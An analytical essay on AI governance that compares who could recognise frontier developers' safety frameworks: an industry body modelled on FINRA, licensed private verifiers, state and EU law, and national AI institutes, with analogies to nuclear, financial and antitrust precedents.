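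Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* offers the nuclear industry as a precedent. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and public support for nuclear power fell to 46%, from 69% two years earlier. The accident hurt every operator, so the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety at every plant. The institute's inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants, who know what to look for.

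The comparison has limits. Most nuclear operators at the time were regional utilities that did not compete for customers, so they could tell each other about embarrassing mistakes at little commercial cost. They also answered to a federal regulator that could shut down a reactor. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and have no comparable regulator.

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's record partly supports this. Its own review in 2009 found that it had missed chances to investigate Allen Stanford, who was running a $7 billion fraud and owned one of its member firms. The SEC had missed chances too, so adding a public agency does not guarantee that fraud will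 be investigated.

李 reports a more cynical criticism from someone who worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. This person thinks companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, whether or not it solves anything.

Defenders of the plan can reply that no federal law is close to passing, so without self-regulation there may be no common standard in the near future. This is a decent reason to let SAFA start, but it does not show that SAFA should make the final decisions. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the success of a body modelled on FINRA will depend on early design choices. Funding is one of these. If three companies pay equal shares, suspending one puts a third of the budget at risk, so the body might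 hesitate to do it. Requiring members to pay into a fund for several years, even while suspended, would make suspension easier.

### Competitors and competition law

The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs rules but objects to who is writing them. His complaint could be correct, though Cohere has a reason to make it, because its framework came last in SaferAI's assessment and the company might struggle to meet a demanding baseline.

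The cost of meeting a baseline can exclude smaller competitors. A $1 million audit is trivial for a developer with revenue of $50 billion, but would take 5% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. The content of a baseline can also exclude competitors. If it required developers to check the identity of every user, nobody could release an open model, however weak. Applying this rule only above a stated level of capability would avoid most of the harm to small developers.

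American competition law has dealt with a similar problem. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and they narrowly won. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a leading steel producer had no immunity from antitrust law for this, even though many governments routinely adopted the code.

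SAFA would have a stronger legal position if it published its criteria, gave outsiders a real vote and allowed appeals. Agreements that restrict the products themselves would be harder to defend. In its November proposal, OpenAI asked the industry to limit how far AI can surpass human capabilities until developers have shown that their safeguards are sufficient. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Such a limit may well be good for safety, but antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back better products.

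Courts have sometimes exempted conduct from antitrust law because the SEC supervises it closely. A purely private body that decided which AI safety frameworks count would lack this protection. Congress could grant an exemption but would presumably want public supervision in return.

### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a different division of labour in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide which outcomes it wanted, such as an acceptable rate of accidents, and license private regulators that could show how they would achieve them. Every company in the market would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that did not achieve the outcomes.

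Fathom, an American non-profit, has promoted a voluntary version that relies on independent verification organisations. If a developer passed verification, courts would presume it had taken proper care, though an injured person could still rebut that presumption.

California's SB 813 takes up this idea. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the bill would have the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Each body would submit its own plan to ensure that developers reduced their risks, and the attorney general would decide whether the plan was good enough. This is unusually close to GFSI's method, because a public official would compare several private frameworks with one set of statutory requirements and could later revoke a designation. The bill also offered certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The legislature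 has since amended it, so the original text is not a reliable guide to current law.

The 2025 version of another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have a state agency keep a public register of AI auditors and take complaints about them. A register would fill a small part of the gap that Desai found in the Accord, though being listed would not show that an auditor was competent.

Scholl compares licensed verifiers with credit rating agencies and objects that the verifiers will compete for developers' business on speed and cost. For a frontier developer, speed would probably matter much more. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $50 million a week. A strict verifier charges $1.5 million and takes ten weeks, while a lenient one charges $400,000 and takes three. Choosing the lenient verifier saves the developer $1.1 million in fees and avoids $350 million in delayed sales, so the developer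 would choose it even if the strict verifier charged nothing.

Supporters of licensing reply that a lenient verifier would lose its licence. Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, the government would notice that the verifier's customers had too many accidents. This could work for common failures, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice. It would not work for catastrophes, which are too rare to measure, so the government would have to recheck some of the verifier's work or plant known faults to see whether the verifier finds them.

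Assigning verifiers to developers would remove most of the verifiers' incentive to be lenient, but it would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark's plan depends on.

Licensing does not solve the technical problems either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise, but warns that reliable tests are still hard to build and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

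### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, lets developers write their own frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. This should also produce evidence for better laws later. The report says California still needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

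New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which, according to Tam in *United States*, introduces annual independent compliance audits from 2028. A health ministry elsewhere might find these audits useful, but it would need to know what requirements the auditors used. If most of the detailed requirements come from the developer's own framework, a clean audit mainly shows that the company followed its own rules.

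Several bills in Congress would require independent audits, tests before release or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois requirements into federal law and override the states (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI. Its proposal would harmonise state requirements, so no state would need to recognise another's. But states could not compensate if Congress later weakened the law.

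The European Union's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Providers must document their models, inform companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. For the most capable models, they must also run tests, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

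A developer that signs the EU's code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the legal duties it covers, but the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, would give more legal security. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 does not have this effect by itself. A developer that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard has to convince the Commission that its own method is adequate.

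The best argument for letting governments decide is that they can act for people who are not the developers' customers and can compel unwilling companies to take part. The usual objections are that governments revise rules slowly and lack expertise. CAISI's troubles suggest that the objection about expertise is fair, at least in the United States, but a government can hire experts more easily than a private body can acquire legal powers.

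### Accepting another jurisdiction's framework

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act automatically accepts compliance with a foreign framework. But SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of critical safety incidents, designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal document can then meet California's reporting duty by doing so. This provision is much narrower than the proposal in OpenAI's letter to Newsom, since it covers only incident reports and only federal rules.

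In Europe, a developer could submit the evidence it had prepared for California, but the Commission would judge it against the EU's own duties. The AI Act allows foreign bodies to assess some high-risk AI systems, but not general-purpose models, if the EU has an agreement with their country. Those bodies would apply European requirements, so the arrangement resembles the older trade agreements on test results.

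Developers can still save some work without formal recognition. The American state laws have enough in common that one well-documented audit could probably supply most of the evidence each one requires. But each state would decide for itself whether that evidence was good enough, and a developer would not know in advance.

### Cooperation between national AI institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A wider international network of institutes has run joint tests of how models behave in different languages and of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Members run comparable tests on the same model and study why their results differ.

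Accepting one another's results would go much further. If the British institute found that a model gives no useful help with biological weapons, the Japanese institute would need to know exactly how the model was tested before relying on that finding. But the British institute may have promised the developer to keep some of the details secret. In a joint exercise, the Japanese institute can see how the test works because it runs part of it, and it keeps the right to repeat any part it doubts.

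Joint tests still seem a sensible way to start. If ten institutes keep getting similar results from the same test, they have good evidence that the result doesn't depend much on who runs it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed giving the institutes a central role in standards work as well. Countries would cooperate on several tracks, and the institutes would keep these consistent. But an institute that finds a serious problem often has no power to stop a release. The British institute, for instance, has mostly depended on developers' voluntary cooperation.

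In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Trager (2026) argues for a permanent international standards body modelled on those in global finance. He considers this more realistic than a binding treaty between China and the United States on the pace of AI, which he thinks is unlikely for now. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, for example, has no legal power over banks, but its members agree on standards, such as how much capital a bank should hold, and then put them into national law. This can be slow, as when the United States had still not put the last part of the Basel III standards into effect eight years after the committee finished them in 2017.

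In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with EU members, admit to their markets only models that have passed agreed tests and independent audits. The countries would also share test facilities and systems for reporting incidents. Developers would find it hard to ignore so many customers at once, but the countries would have to be willing to go without the newest models while businesses elsewhere used them. A developer might wait for one of the governments to give in.

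Britain may try something similar. It wants to use its G20 presidency to build a regulatory coalition of willing countries, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he will outline his ideas at a G20 meeting in Florida in December. King Charles launched a separate set of AI principles with industry support on 4 December, but they are not meant to shape regulation.

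### How the candidates compare

| Who decides | Independence from developers | Expertise | Speed of revision | Power to withdraw recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company | None | High for its own models | Days or weeks | None |
| SAFA, as reported | Low, unless outsiders control its decisions | Probably high | Probably months | Not yet defined |
| Licensed verifiers | Moderate, but developers choose and pay them | Potentially high | Probably months | The government can revoke a licence, if other verifiers can take over |
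| National regulator | High, though less independent of politicians | Uneven | Often years for laws, faster for guidance | Strong where it can impose fines or block sales |
| International body | High, though governments may protect their own companies | High if national institutes pool staff | Slow | Depends on each member country |

These are rough judgements about bodies that mostly do not exist yet. No single candidate seems good at everything, partly because so many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that a recognition body would judge.

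Several bodies could share the work. A public authority could set the outcomes in the baseline and make the final decision to recognise a framework or withdraw recognition. National institutes could maintain the accepted test methods, which need frequent revision, and accredited private auditors could check the companies. Developers could propose requirements and supply evidence, but not vote on their own frameworks. SAFA could do useful technical work in this arrangement even if Congress never gave it FINRA's powers.

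Political interference would be the main risk, so developers would need a right of appeal to a court. Because an appeal could take months, the authority would also need the power to suspend recognition until the court ruled.

If reviewers found a serious gap in OpenAI's framework a week before a major release, SAFA would have to act against one of the companies that pay for it, and a licensed verifier might lose its largest customer. A public authority could suspend recognition without losing income, but it would probably need engineers from outside government to check whether the reviewers were right.
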